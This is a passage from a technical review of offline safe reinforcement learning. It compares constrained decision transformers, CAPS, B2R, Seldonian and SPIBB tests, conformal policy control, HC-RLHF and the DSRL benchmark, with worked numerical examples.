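Liu and colleagues give cost priority by adding artificial examples to the log:

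1. Draw a cost limit at random from the range of logged costs, and a reward too high for that cost.
2. Find the logged trajectory with the highest reward within the limit.
3. Copy it, and add a constant to all its reward labels and another to all its cost labels, so that they start at the impossible request.

For the request above, the program copies trajectory 3, adds 25 to each reward label and 1 to each cost label, and leaves the states and actions unchanged. The network so trained learns to respond to an impossible request with the best safe behaviour in the log.

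Liu and colleagues tested this on five simulated-robot tasks with a limit of 10. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with reward on a scale where 100 is the best logged trajectory:

| Version | Reward | Cost, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| Without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| With deterministic actions | 86.0 | 4.55 |
| Plain decision transformer with a cost target | 86.4 | 4.42 |
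| Imitation of safe trajectories only | 71.0 | 0.39 |

The full method met the average-cost limit on all five tasks, and the version without relabelling exceeded it on all five. In a second test, Liu and colleagues held the cost target fixed and raised the reward target. Without relabelling, the realised cost kept rising until it passed the limit. With relabelling, the reward levelled off and the cost stayed within the limit.

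Relabelling always copies the best-looking safe trajectory, so one lucky trajectory can be used for many requests. Sampling from several trajectories near the frontier reduces this problem. In the earlier test with false low-cost labels, sampling kept the average cost within the limit even at the 2 per cent rate, where the filter had failed.

Liu and colleagues use a small example to show why random actions also matter. Three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The first two have no cost. The third has a cost of 10 but never appears in the log, so the network wrongly predicts that it is safe. A deterministic policy always takes the third action, for a cost of 10. A policy that chooses in proportion to reward takes it half the time, for an average cost of 5. Choosing randomly therefore helps with an average-cost limit, but both policies break a hard constraint.

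### Switching between policies

Chemingui and colleagues' method, CAPS, leaves the limit out of training altogether. It trains one critic for reward and one for cost, then at least two policies. One policy pursues only reward and another only low cost. Any others maximise the reward critic minus λ times the cost critic, each with its own fixed λ. At every state, the program then does the following:

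1. It collects one proposed action from each policy.
2. It discards any action whose predicted future cost, added to the cost so far, exceeds κ.
3. It takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward or, if none remains, the action with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose a ship has accumulated a cost of 6. The reward policy would cut between two anchored vessels, with a predicted future cost of 5, and the cautious policy would turn wide, with a predicted future cost of 1. The totals are 11 and 7, so the ship turns wide if the limit is 10 and cuts through if it is 12. Brahmanage and Kumar's method also tracks the remaining budget, but includes it in the state during training.

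The cost critic predicts cost as if the ship will behave as cautiously as possible after the current action. The reward critic predicts reward as if the ship will pursue it freely, so, like FISOR's, it can count reward that the constraint will later rule out. Chemingui and colleagues replaced both critics with fitted Q-evaluation of the trained policies. The new cost estimates exceeded the limit so often that the program kept falling back on the most cautious action and earned little reward. Replacing only the reward critic made little difference, as one would expect if only the order of the reward predictions matters.

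CAPS has a guarantee, but only for expected cost and only if the cost critic is exact. Over T steps, the expected cost is then at most

max(κ, lowest achievable expected cost) + Tε

where ε is the largest gap in lowest achievable cost between two states that the same action could lead to. In a deterministic system ε is zero, so CAPS meets the limit whenever any policy can. With random outcomes, the bound can be useless. If some action may or may not lead to an unavoidable close approach, and the best policy incurs no further cost either way, ε is at least 1. Over 400 steps, the bound then allows at least 400 extra units, as much as a ship could incur by being too close at every step.

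Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS on the 38 DSRL tasks and averaged each task's cost over three limits. CAPS met the average-cost limit on 34 tasks, or 30 when built on a different offline learner, while the constrained decision transformer met it on 19. CAPS used two policies in this comparison. Using four policies improved the results slightly, and using eight added little more.

The two policies share most of their network, which saves training time and raises reward but can make the cautious policy less cautious. In one car-navigation task with the second learner, a separately trained cautious policy had a cost near zero, while the one with the shared network had a cost of about 20. If even the cautious fallback policy has a cost that high, switching between the policies probably can't meet a much lower limit.

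Another method, CCAC, adapts to limits set after training. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes CCAC as giving the limit to its critics as well as its policy.

### Treating cost as a boundary

Su and colleagues object that the constrained decision transformer treats the requested cost as a target, like the requested reward, when it should be an upper limit. A user who sets a cost limit of 10 would accept a cost of 2. But the network is trained on labels that record each trajectory's actual cost, so it associates a request of 10 with trajectories that cost about 10. Relabelling changes this association only for the best trajectories.

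The data may contain few trajectories close to a given limit, where small errors cause violations. Su and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car that earns reward for speed but incurs a cost above a speed of 10. A policy trained only on cars travelling at 10 kept overshooting and correcting, while one that also learned from slower cars stayed below the limit.

Their method, B2R, deletes every trajectory whose cost exceeds the limit κ and shifts the cost labels of the rest so that they all start at κ. In the six-trajectory log with a limit of 10, it keeps trajectories 1, 2 and 3 and adds 10, 4 and 1 to their cost labels. All three then match a cost request of 10, and the reward request determines which of them the policy imitates.

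B2R stayed within the average-cost limit on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks, again averaged over three limits. Without the shift, cost rose on nearly all of the nine tasks tested, while reward stayed the same. This supports the objection, although the main version of B2R is somewhat less flexible because it filters the log for one limit and must be retrained for another.

Su and colleagues also offer a guarantee, but it assumes that the policy's implicit cost predictions are accurate and leave a margin below the limit, and a log is not enough to confirm this. Even if these assumptions hold, the proof shows only that the cost is at most the limit plus half the margin, so it does not show that the policy stays within the limit.

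*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one policy for many safety limits and adds a cost penalty whose weight adjusts during training. On the DSRL benchmark, it reports better trade-offs between reward and cost than earlier methods.

### Policies that take preference weights

Related work gives the policy a set of weights instead of a limit. A user might put 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on saving energy, and the policy should maximise the weighted sum. Zhu and colleagues built the standard offline dataset for this problem, D4MORL, in 2023. It holds 1.8 million trajectories from six simulated-robot environments, five with two objectives and one with three. The dataset records the weights used for each trajectory. Half the data come from expert policies, and the other half from the same policies with random changes to 65 per cent of their actions.

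The PEDA learners take a weight and a requested return for each objective. Requesting the maximum return on every objective fails because no trajectory achieves them all, so PEDA learns which returns are realistic for each set of weights. The constrained decision transformer has a similar problem when it is given a reward and cost that can't be achieved together.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach with a policy called FP2. It uses rectified flow, a form of flow matching, to generate short sequences of states and actions. The user can give weights as numbers or as a phrase such as "run economically". Training has three stages:

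1. Pre-training uses 70 per cent of the data, with some ranges of weights left out.
2. Mid-training uses only the best trajectories, those on the first two frontiers of that data.
3. Optional post-training adapts the policy to new weights or a new robot in 1,000 update steps.

After the second stage, FP2 had a larger hypervolume than the previous best method, MODULI, in 11 of 12 comparisons on expert data. Across all 36 comparisons, the median improvement was 0.98 per cent in hypervolume and 29 per cent in sparsity. FP2 therefore covers the frontier more evenly but moves it outwards only slightly. Replacing rectified flow with an older diffusion method gave similar results, so most of the gain seems to come from the staged training.

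Yang and colleagues also measured how closely FP2's trade-offs matched the weights it was given. A score of 1 means the result points in the same direction as the reference result, and 0.5 means the two are at right angles. For weights not used in training, FP2 scored between 0.85 and 0.99 in five environments but only 0.54 in the sixth, a one-legged hopping robot. Post-training raised the robot's score to 0.60, but the hypervolume fell slightly.

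Preference weights suit speed and energy, where any balance may be acceptable, but they can't express a hard constraint because they let enough reward make up for a violation. For the ship, a weight of 0.6 on avoiding cost and 0.4 on reward selects route A, which has no violations. If a new route has a reward of 9 and a cost of 2, the same weights select that one instead, and the ship violates the constraint even though the user's instruction hasn't changed.

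Putting all the weight on safety doesn't solve the problem, because the policy then ignores reward when choosing among safe routes. If every route violates the constraint, the policy returns the one that violates it least, with no sign that the constraint is impossible to meet.

### How closely realised cost follows the request

Liu and colleagues tested the constrained decision transformer on their five tasks by fixing the reward target and varying the cost target. Realised cost rose with the target and stayed below it within the range of logged costs, then levelled off when the target exceeded the highest logged cost. A simpler policy that imitated the logged behaviour, with the cost limit as an extra input, did worse at these higher targets. Its cost rose sharply on one task, and its reward fell on the others.

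Levelling off is the right behaviour, but limits above the data are easy to satisfy, because a policy that stays below its limit doesn't violate the constraint. The limits inside the range were also not entirely new to the network, since relabelling had drawn artificial limits from the whole range.

Su and colleagues tested the same method with targets below the true limit, as an engineer might do to leave a safety margin. The table gives realised cost as a percentage of the true limit, averaged over three limits:

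| Task | Target 70% | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 61 | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| AntVelocity | 40 | 47 | 53 | 55 |
| Driving, hard roads | 40 | 40 | 55 | 65 |
| Driving, medium roads | 185 | 197 | 186 | 192 |

On three tasks, the policy's cost stays below the target, often well below it. On the fourth, the cost is nearly twice the limit whatever the target, so setting the target below the limit doesn't help. An engineer with only the logged data could not easily tell which kind of task they had.

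B2R can also serve several limits if its training data include a relabelled copy of the log for each. Su and colleagues trained one policy for limits of 10, 20 and 40, and their results correspond to these average costs:

| Task | Limit 10 | Limit 20 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, easy roads | 4.8 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| BallCircle | 9.0 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| AntVelocity | 7.3 | 10.6 | 12.8 |

Eight of the nine results are within the limit. The exception is the limit of 20 on the easy roads. A policy trained only for that limit also exceeded it there, so sharing one policy was probably not the cause. The test used the same three limits as training, so it does not show how the policy behaves at limits between them.

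Agreement gets worse as limits tighten. Chemingui and colleagues counted how many of the 38 DSRL tasks each method kept within the average-cost limit. The higher limit in each row applies to the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a group of robot navigation and running tasks, and the lower one to the rest:

| Limits | CAPS | Constrained decision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 16 |
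| 20 and 40 | 33 | 20 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 25 |

The main result for CAPS, 34 tasks, is higher than the count at any single limit. This result averages cost over the last three rows, so a policy can offset breaking the tight limit by staying well below the loose ones, which doesn't help a user who needs the tight limit.

The results for a hard constraint are weaker still. Su and colleagues compared B2R with FISOR on six tasks with cost limits of 5 or 10. On three robot tasks, FISOR had no violations, while B2R earned more reward but incurred 58 to 99 per cent of the allowed cost. On three driving tasks, B2R earned more reward at the same or lower cost, but had some violations on two of them.

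Setting the cost target to zero does not make the constrained decision transformer a method for hard constraints. It directs the network to imitate trajectories without violations, some of which may have avoided them by luck. Liu and colleagues list zero violations as an unsolved problem for their method.

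## What safety guarantee can logged data support before deployment?

On one of Su and colleagues' driving tasks, the constrained decision transformer's cost was nearly twice the limit, whatever target they set. They discovered this by running the policy in a simulator. An engineer with only logged data needs another way to identify such a policy before deployment.

To support a safety guarantee, the upper confidence bound on a policy's average cost must be below the limit, not just the estimate. Suppose the cost limit is 10 and a new policy has an estimated average cost of 8, based on 100 episodes that were not used in training. If the estimates for single episodes have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the average is 2, and the 95 per cent upper bound is about 8 + 1.66 × 2 = 11.3, so the data do not show that the policy meets the limit. With 400 episodes and the same average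 and standard deviation, the bound is about 9.6, and the policy passes. If a policy's true average cost exceeds the limit, a test like this approves it at most 5 per cent of the time.

### The Seldonian scheme

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built this kind of test into the learning algorithm itself. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a fictional character. The user supplies a tolerance δ and a function g that is positive when a policy's behaviour is unacceptable. The algorithm must then satisfy

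Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns. For an average-cost constraint, g is the policy's expected cost minus κ. The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the log into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a single candidate that has high reward and looks likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper bound on g with confidence 1 − δ.
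4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "no solution found", in which case the engineer can keep the baseline policy.

The test data can support only one test at the stated error rate. If an engineer adjusts the policy after each failure and tests ten candidates on the same data, each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of approving an unsafe one may be as high as 50 per cent.

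The parameter δ limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, not the share of returned policies that are unsafe. If every candidate is unsafe and 5 per cent of them pass the safety test by luck, the guarantee still holds at δ = 5 per cent, even though every policy the algorithm returns is unsafe.

The guarantee also depends on how the algorithm computes the bound. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the test results is normally distributed, which can be badly wrong when high costs are rare. Suppose the limit on average cost is 1, and a policy has a cost of 400 in 1 per cent of episodes and zero in the rest. Its average cost is 4, but 100 test episodes have a 37 per cent chance of all having zero cost. If they do, the t-test gives an upper bound of zero and the algorithm accepts the policy. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*.

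Hoeffding's inequality avoids that assumption and requires only the range of possible costs, but it needs many more episodes to reach the same margin. If an episode's cost can range from 0 to 400, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is 400 × √(ln 20/(2n)), where n is the number of episodes. The margin is about 24 with 400 episodes, and reducing it to 2 takes about 60,000. Reweighting the log widens the margin further, because the range grows with the largest weight.

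Thomas and colleagues tested the Seldonian learner on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the insulin dose before a meal, and each episode lasts a day. The constraint is that a new policy must not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar. An ordinary learner often returned policies that increased it, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian learner never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. However, the constraint compares averages, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce dangerous days.

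### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

A learner can also limit its risk during training by changing the baseline policy only where the log has plenty of examples. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, do this for problems with several objectives. SPIBB stands for "safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping". The original version changes an action's probability only if the log contains more than a set number of examples of that action in that state. Satija and colleagues build on a softer version, which gives each state a budget for change:

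Σₐ e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_β(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here π_β is both the baseline and the policy that produced the log, and e(s,a) is an error estimate that shrinks as examples accumulate. Suppose e is 1/√n for an action with n examples, and ε is 0.06. Suppose the log contains, for one state, 400 examples of holding course, 100 of turning slightly and 4 of turning hard, so the errors are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The learner can move up to 0.06/(0.05 + 0.1) = 40 percentage points of probability from holding course to turning slightly, but only about 11 points to turning hard.

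For each objective separately, the new policy's actions must also be at least as good on average as the baseline's in every state, according to a model estimated from the log. Within these limits, the learner maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, using weights the user chooses. A badly chosen weight therefore can't sacrifice safety for reward, at least according to the model.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value on each objective in the real system falls by no more than εv_max/(1 − γ), where v_max is the largest possible value. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the permitted loss equals v_max. The experiments also used ε values of 0.1 and 1, for which the formula permits losses larger than any that could occur. The main support for the method is therefore its experimental results.

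Satija and colleagues first tested the method on 100 random 10-by-10 grids, in which an agent must reach the opposite corner and avoid pits. They varied the baseline's quality, the user's weights and the size of the log, from 10 to 2,000 trajectories. A policy failed if it did worse than the baseline on either objective. A learner that only maximised the weighted sum failed often at every log size. Adding the model-based condition for each objective helped, but the failure rate was still high with small logs. Adding the budget as well kept failures below the 10 per cent tolerance at every log size. A Seldonian method that tests policies with importance weights also stayed below the tolerance, but SPIBB with tuned settings improved more on the baseline with the same amount of data.

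The second test used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Satija and colleagues grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states. The actions were 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. A patient's survival earned 100 and a death cost 100. The other objective was to avoid rare treatments, with a penalty of 10 each time the policy chose an action with fewer than 10 examples in that state. The table gives doubly robust estimates on held-out patients:

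| Policy | Survival return (higher is better) | Rare-treatment penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Maximises survival, no safeguards | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Maximises survival, SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Weights both equally, no safeguards | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Weights both equally, SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |

SPIBB did at least as well as the clinicians on both measures, but the estimates are hard to believe. If we ignore discounting, a value of 64.8 corresponds to about 82 per cent of patients surviving, and 97.7 to about 99 per cent. The policy with the 97.7 estimate gives vasopressors in 562 of the 722 states where clinicians usually give none, and in 295 of those states the dose is large. The log has few examples of such treatment, so the estimate depends heavily on a model. Clinicians may also have acted on signs missing from the records, which could make the drugs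 look better than they are, just as unrecorded visibility could make the route through the anchorage look safer than it is.

The SPIBB policy with equal weights gives vasopressors in 93 of those 722 states, which is less aggressive but still a large departure from common practice. Its survival estimate is also much higher than that of the SPIBB policy that maximises survival alone. An exact learner could not produce that result under identical limits, so it probably reflects different tuning or errors in the model. Satija and colleagues warn that the estimates are only a proxy for real performance and do not claim that the policies are ready for use.

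### Testing thousands of candidates

Companies often have thousands of candidate policies that differ only slightly, which makes a held-out test expensive. Cho and colleagues designed SNPL, short for "safe noisy policy learning", for this case. The user names a *goal* outcome to increase and one or more *guardrail* outcomes to protect. For each guardrail j, the new policy π must satisfy

V_j(π) ≥ (1 + w_j) V_j(π₀)

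where V_j is the average of outcome j, π₀ is the baseline policy and w_j is zero or negative. With w_j at −0.05, the policy may give up 5 per cent of the baseline's value. SNPL returns the baseline unless it can show, with confidence 1 − α, that a new policy meets every guardrail.

One standard way to do this is to choose a policy on half the data and test it on the other half. Halving the data makes the margin of error about 41 per cent wider. It also makes the choice unreliable, because a policy that looks safe in one half often fails in the other. The other standard way is a Bonferroni correction, which uses all the data but requires the wider joint margins described earlier. For 2,949 policies, two guardrails and an α of 10 per cent, the main term of Cho and colleagues' margin is 83 per cent larger than for a single policy.

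SNPL uses all the data both to choose a shortlist of policies and to test it. It adds random noise to each policy's lower bound and to the pass mark, and stops once the shortlist is full. The noise makes the selection *ε-stable*, meaning that replacing one person's record changes the probability of any shortlist by a factor of at most e^ε. Such a shortlist can't be closely fitted to chance patterns in the data, so the same data can still test it after a small correction. In the experiments ε was 0.1/√n, and the correction reduced α from 10 per cent to about 8. With a shortlist of ten, the main term is about 32 per cent wider than for a single policy. After testing, SNPL returns the shortlisted policy with the highest estimated goal outcome among those that pass every guardrail.

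Cho and colleagues tested it on a randomised trial of text messages at a large technology company. The trial gave each user one of two treatments with equal probability. The candidates were 2,949 rules for deciding which treatment each user gets. Building these rules used most of the trial's 1.2 million observations, which left about 13,000 for choosing and testing. The goal was to keep more users. The guardrails were that user retention must not fall and that the cost of messages may rise by at most 50 per cent.

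With samples of about 12,000 observations and bounds that hold at any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3 per cent of 300 runs, while no alternative did so in more than 34 per cent. SNPL's average gain in retention was 150 per cent larger than the next best method's, and it never returned a policy that broke a guardrail.

Every method needed less data when it used normal approximations, but the results were less reliable. With 500 observations or fewer, up to 44 per cent of the policies that one version of data splitting returned broke a guardrail. At 4,000 observations, the Bonferroni method gained more than SNPL.

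The noise may help mainly by limiting how many policies SNPL has to test. The published formula gives the noise on each score a scale of at least 29 at 12,000 observations, although the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. If the experiment followed that formula, the shortlist was close to a random draw, and it worked because so many candidates were good that ten random ones nearly always included one that could pass. On synthetic data, SNPL returned a new policy in only about 20 per cent of runs, compared with 54 to 63 per cent for Bonferroni. Cho and colleagues attribute this to clearer differences between policies in that data, but a nearly random shortlist would have the same effect if few candidates could pass.

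SNPL also needs the exact probabilities with which the trial assigned treatments, and it covers only one decision per person.

### Limiting expected risk

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a policy whose risk is already acceptable and a more ambitious one that nobody has run. Their method works out how far to move from the safe policy π₀ towards the ambitious policy π₁. It uses a cap β:

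π^β(a|s) ∝ min{π₁(a|s), β π₀(a|s)}

Suppose a ship following the safe policy takes route A on 90 per cent of voyages and route C on 10 per cent, and the ambitious policy does the reverse. With β at 1, each route gets a weight of 0.1 before rescaling, so the ship takes each route half the time. For any β between 1/9 and 9, it takes route C with probability β/(1 + β). If taking route C counts as a loss of 1 and the user accepts an average loss of 0.3, the largest acceptable β is 3/7.

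The method does not know the loss in advance. It estimates it by reweighting data from the safe policy, and adds an imaginary extra case with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. It then raises β from its lowest value and stops before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance α. The expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) ε

where B is the largest possible loss. Here ε measures how much β would change, as a proportion, if one of the observations were different. With α at 0.1, B at 1 and ε at 0.05, the bound is 0.145.

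The guarantee assumes that the safe policy's risk is at most α, that both policies' probabilities are known, and that the situations in which the policy is used do not change. It also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation to obtain, so the experiments used approximations.

An *expected-risk* bound limits the average risk over the logs the engineer might have had, unlike the *high-probability* bounds of Seldonian methods. Suppose nine logs in ten lead to a policy with a risk of 5 per cent and the tenth leads to one with a risk of 50 per cent. The average risk is 9.5 per cent, which meets a limit of 10 per cent. A Seldonian method with δ at 5 per cent would not allow this, because one log in ten produces a policy that exceeds the limit. An engineer with a single log cannot tell whether it is the unlucky one. But a high-probability bound does not limit how bad the exceptions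 are, so with δ at 5 per cent, one log in twenty could lead to a policy that always fails.

High-probability bounds usually reduce performance more than bounds on an average do. In a test on medical question answering, a related method by Prinster and colleagues removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers. It kept the average share of false claims within every limit they tried and retained more true claims than a method with a high-probability guarantee.

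One test of conformal policy control involved designing sequences that mimic problems in molecular biology. Without the method, more than 80 per cent of the proposed sequences were soon infeasible. With the limit α set above 0.6, the search found slightly better sequences than with no limit, probably because it wasted fewer trials. An average limit suits this task because an infeasible sequence wastes only one trial.

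### High-confidence tests for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian test to Safe-RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, keeps the separate reward and cost models but splits the prompts into two sets. It uses one set to tune the language model under a deliberately strict constraint:

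average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

The user sets the limit τ, and K depends on the confidence level and the amount of data. Training compares many versions of the model on the same prompts, so Chittepu and colleagues enlarge K to offset the winner's curse. The tuned model then answers the held-out prompts, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is above τ, HC-RLHF returns "no solution found". This step needs no reweighting because the tuned model writes new answers for the test.

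In 30 trials on a small Qwen model with δ at 10 per cent, no returned model had an average cost above the limit. Thirty trials are barely enough to support a failure rate of at most 10 per cent, because a true rate of 9.5 per cent would still produce no failures about 5 per cent of the time. In a separate comparison with one run per limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe-RLHF missed the two strictest.

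The test certifies an average score from the cost model. HC-RLHF trains that model only on judgements of which of two answers is more harmful, so adding the same number to every cost would fit the judgements equally well. The training therefore does not fix what a cost of zero means, yet the 30 trials used zero as the limit. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe-RLHF's on 46 and more harmful on 29. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, but people trying to get round the safeguards will not.

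In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit the share of safety prompts on which fine-tuning raises the model's loss by more than a threshold. They object to limits on average harm because an average can hide a small share of very bad cases.

A share is hard to optimise directly, so the method limits a smoother quantity that is never smaller than the share. With the main settings, a threshold of 0.1 and a share of 5 per cent, this becomes a very tight limit on the average rise, which can be at most 0.005 when falls count as zero. The limit applies to the 5,000 training examples, so a claim about new prompts would still need a held-out test.

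### Why clean runs can't prove a hard constraint

All these guarantees concern averages or shares, and a hard constraint requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero. Suppose an engineer runs a policy n times and sees no violation. If the true rate is p per run, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n:

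| Clean runs | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

One ship would need almost four years of continuous sailing to make 30,000 passages through the Singapore Strait, at a little over an hour each. A single violation in those 30,000 passages would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the engineer would need about 47,000 passages in total to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

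The bound stays above zero no matter how many runs there are. If a Seldonian algorithm had to show that the violation rate is zero, using a bound that is valid at any sample size, it would always return "no solution found". A t-test would approve a policy after a few clean runs, but only because the estimated variance is zero when every run in the sample is clean, even though the system itself may vary. To rule out violations, an engineer needs knowledge from outside the data, such as a reliable model of how the ship moves.

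The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and take place under the conditions of actual use. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers from one language model to one prompt and found no harmful answers with the randomness setting at 0.7, but four with it at 1.0. The absence of harmful answers at the lower setting was therefore weak evidence of safety at the higher one.

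A log also omits violations that nobody noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical treatments, recommends against relying on a count of zero without checking how thoroughly the trial's researchers looked for harm. For example, the strait's log would not include a near miss with a small boat that carries no AIS transmitter.

### How much a reweighted log is worth

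The 3/n rule applies to runs of the policy itself, but before deployment the engineer has only runs of the behaviour policy. Reweighting them gives a less precise answer than the size of the log suggests. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It equals n when all the weights are the same and falls as they become more uneven. Take a log of 10,000 voyages in which captains chose route C 1 per cent of the time, and a new policy that chooses it half the time:

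| Route | Voyages | Weight | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,900 | 0.5/0.99 = 0.505 | 5,000 | 2,525 |
| C | 100 | 0.5/0.01 = 50 | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 10,000 | 252,525 |

The effective sample size is 10,000²/252,525, or about 396. If the log contains no violations, the 3/n bound on the violation rate is 0.03 per cent with n = 10,000 and about 0.76 per cent with n = 396. Even the second bound is too optimistic, because the log has only 100 voyages on route C and the violation rate there could be as high as 3 per cent. The new policy takes that route half the time, so its overall rate could be about 1.5 per cent. The effective sample size measures how uneven the weights are, but doesn't account for all the evidence about the riskier route coming from 100 voyages.

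Longer episodes reduce it much faster, because the weights of the steps multiply. Even if the captains take a deterministic policy's action 99 per cent of the time, only about 1.8 per cent of 400-step passages match that policy at every step. To get 30,000 clean passages that match, the engineer would need about 1.7 million in the log.

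## How close do current methods come to the frontier, and do benchmarks show it?

A log contains limited evidence for assessing a policy, so researchers usually train the policy on the log alone and then test it in a simulator, which can generate as many new episodes as their computing budget allows. Most published comparisons do this with DSRL, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues.

### How DSRL makes its logs

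DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators, with just over 75,000 logged trajectories:

| Simulator | Tasks | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | Steers a point or a car around hazards (16 tasks), or makes a robot move fast under a speed limit (5 tasks) |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | Makes a ball, car, drone or ant run or circle without leaving a safe region or, in some tasks, going too fast |
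| MetaDrive | 9 | Drives a car on easy, medium or hard roads in sparse, average or dense traffic |

Liu and colleagues generated these logs by training several constrained learners inside the simulators, rather than by recording ordinary operation. They gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training and kept the policies fairly random so that they would try more actions. They then plotted every trajectory by its reward return and cost return, and used a density filter to thin out the crowded parts of the plot. The remaining trajectories range from slow and cautious to fast and reckless.

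The benchmark scores each policy on normalised reward and normalised cost. Normalised reward is (R − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), where R is the policy's reward return and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest reward returns logged for the task. A score of 1 therefore matches the highest-reward logged trajectory, regardless of its cost. Normalised cost is the policy's cost return divided by the limit κ, so a policy passes if its average is at most 1.

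The original protocol trains each method at three limits (20, 40 and 80 on Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere), with three runs per limit. Each trained policy is tested for 20 episodes, and the published figure is the average over all episodes.

### Why such logs may flatter a method

For almost any limit, a DSRL log contains trajectories from an expert policy trained in the simulator under a similar limit, so much of the offline learner's job is to find and copy those trajectories. A port has no such experts, and its log would contain mostly what captains normally do, with few examples of the best speed at each level of risk.

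The density filter also changes how often each outcome appears in the log. Suppose a policy collides on one voyage in 100, and the log has 1,000 of its voyages. On the plot, 990 form a cluster at zero cost and 10 form another at a higher cost. If the filter keeps ten from each cluster, collisions rise from 1% of the policy's logged voyages to half. This higher share probably helps a critic trained on the filtered log learn where the danger is, but not how likely it is.

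The collection method can also make learning harder. In the running tasks that Keswani and colleagues checked, very few trajectories had no violations, so a learner that must avoid every violation has few examples to copy, whereas a log from careful operators would contain plenty.

Liu and colleagues also provide filters that make the data harder to learn from. One deletes the higher-reward half of the low-cost trajectories, which leaves a "tempting" log where high reward nearly always comes with high cost. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, policies trained on such logs usually had higher costs. Another filter relabels a few high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, which badly hurt the performance of some methods, including CPQ on Safety-Gymnasium. The main comparisons all use the standard logs, so they test the methods under fairly favorable conditions.

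### The 2023 results

These are the averages that Liu and colleagues published for 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks:

| Method | Reward | Cost, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the whole log | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| Imitation of trajectories within the limit | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.41 | 2.88 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.40 | 2.06 |
| CPQ | 0.36 | 3.15 |
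| COptiDICE | 0.23 | 1.54 |

Across all 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, only the simplest method, which imitates the trajectories that stayed within the cost limit, had an average cost within that limit. It averaged a reward of 0.34 and a cost of 0.75. The constrained decision transformer averaged a higher reward, 0.54, but its average cost of 1.06 was slightly over the limit.

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. On PointButton1, where a simulated robot must press buttons, the transformer earned a reward of 0.53 with a cost 1.68 times the limit. Imitation kept its cost to 0.52 times the limit but earned only 0.06, giving up almost all the reward. On the half-cheetah, the transformer had both a higher reward than imitation (1.00 against 0.88) and a lower cost (0.01 against 0.54), so there was no trade-off between them. Imitation met the limit on 17 of the 21 tasks and the transformer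 on nine. Liu and colleagues' table lists imitation's cost on CarCircle2 as 3.38 times the limit, although they write that imitation stayed below the limit on every task.

The methods with cost critics far exceeded the cost limit on some tasks and earned very little reward on others. CPQ's cost was 12.51 times the limit on CarButton2, while on the driving tasks it had almost no cost and earned slightly less reward than the worst logged trajectory. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in predicted cost.

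### Stricter limits

Zheng and colleagues lowered the limits to 10 on Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, and tested 26 of the tasks. FISOR, their method based on feasibility scores, was the only one whose average cost met the limit on all of them:

| Method | Tasks within the limit, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| FISOR | 26 |
| CPQ | 13 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 8 |
| TREBI (a diffusion method) | 5 |
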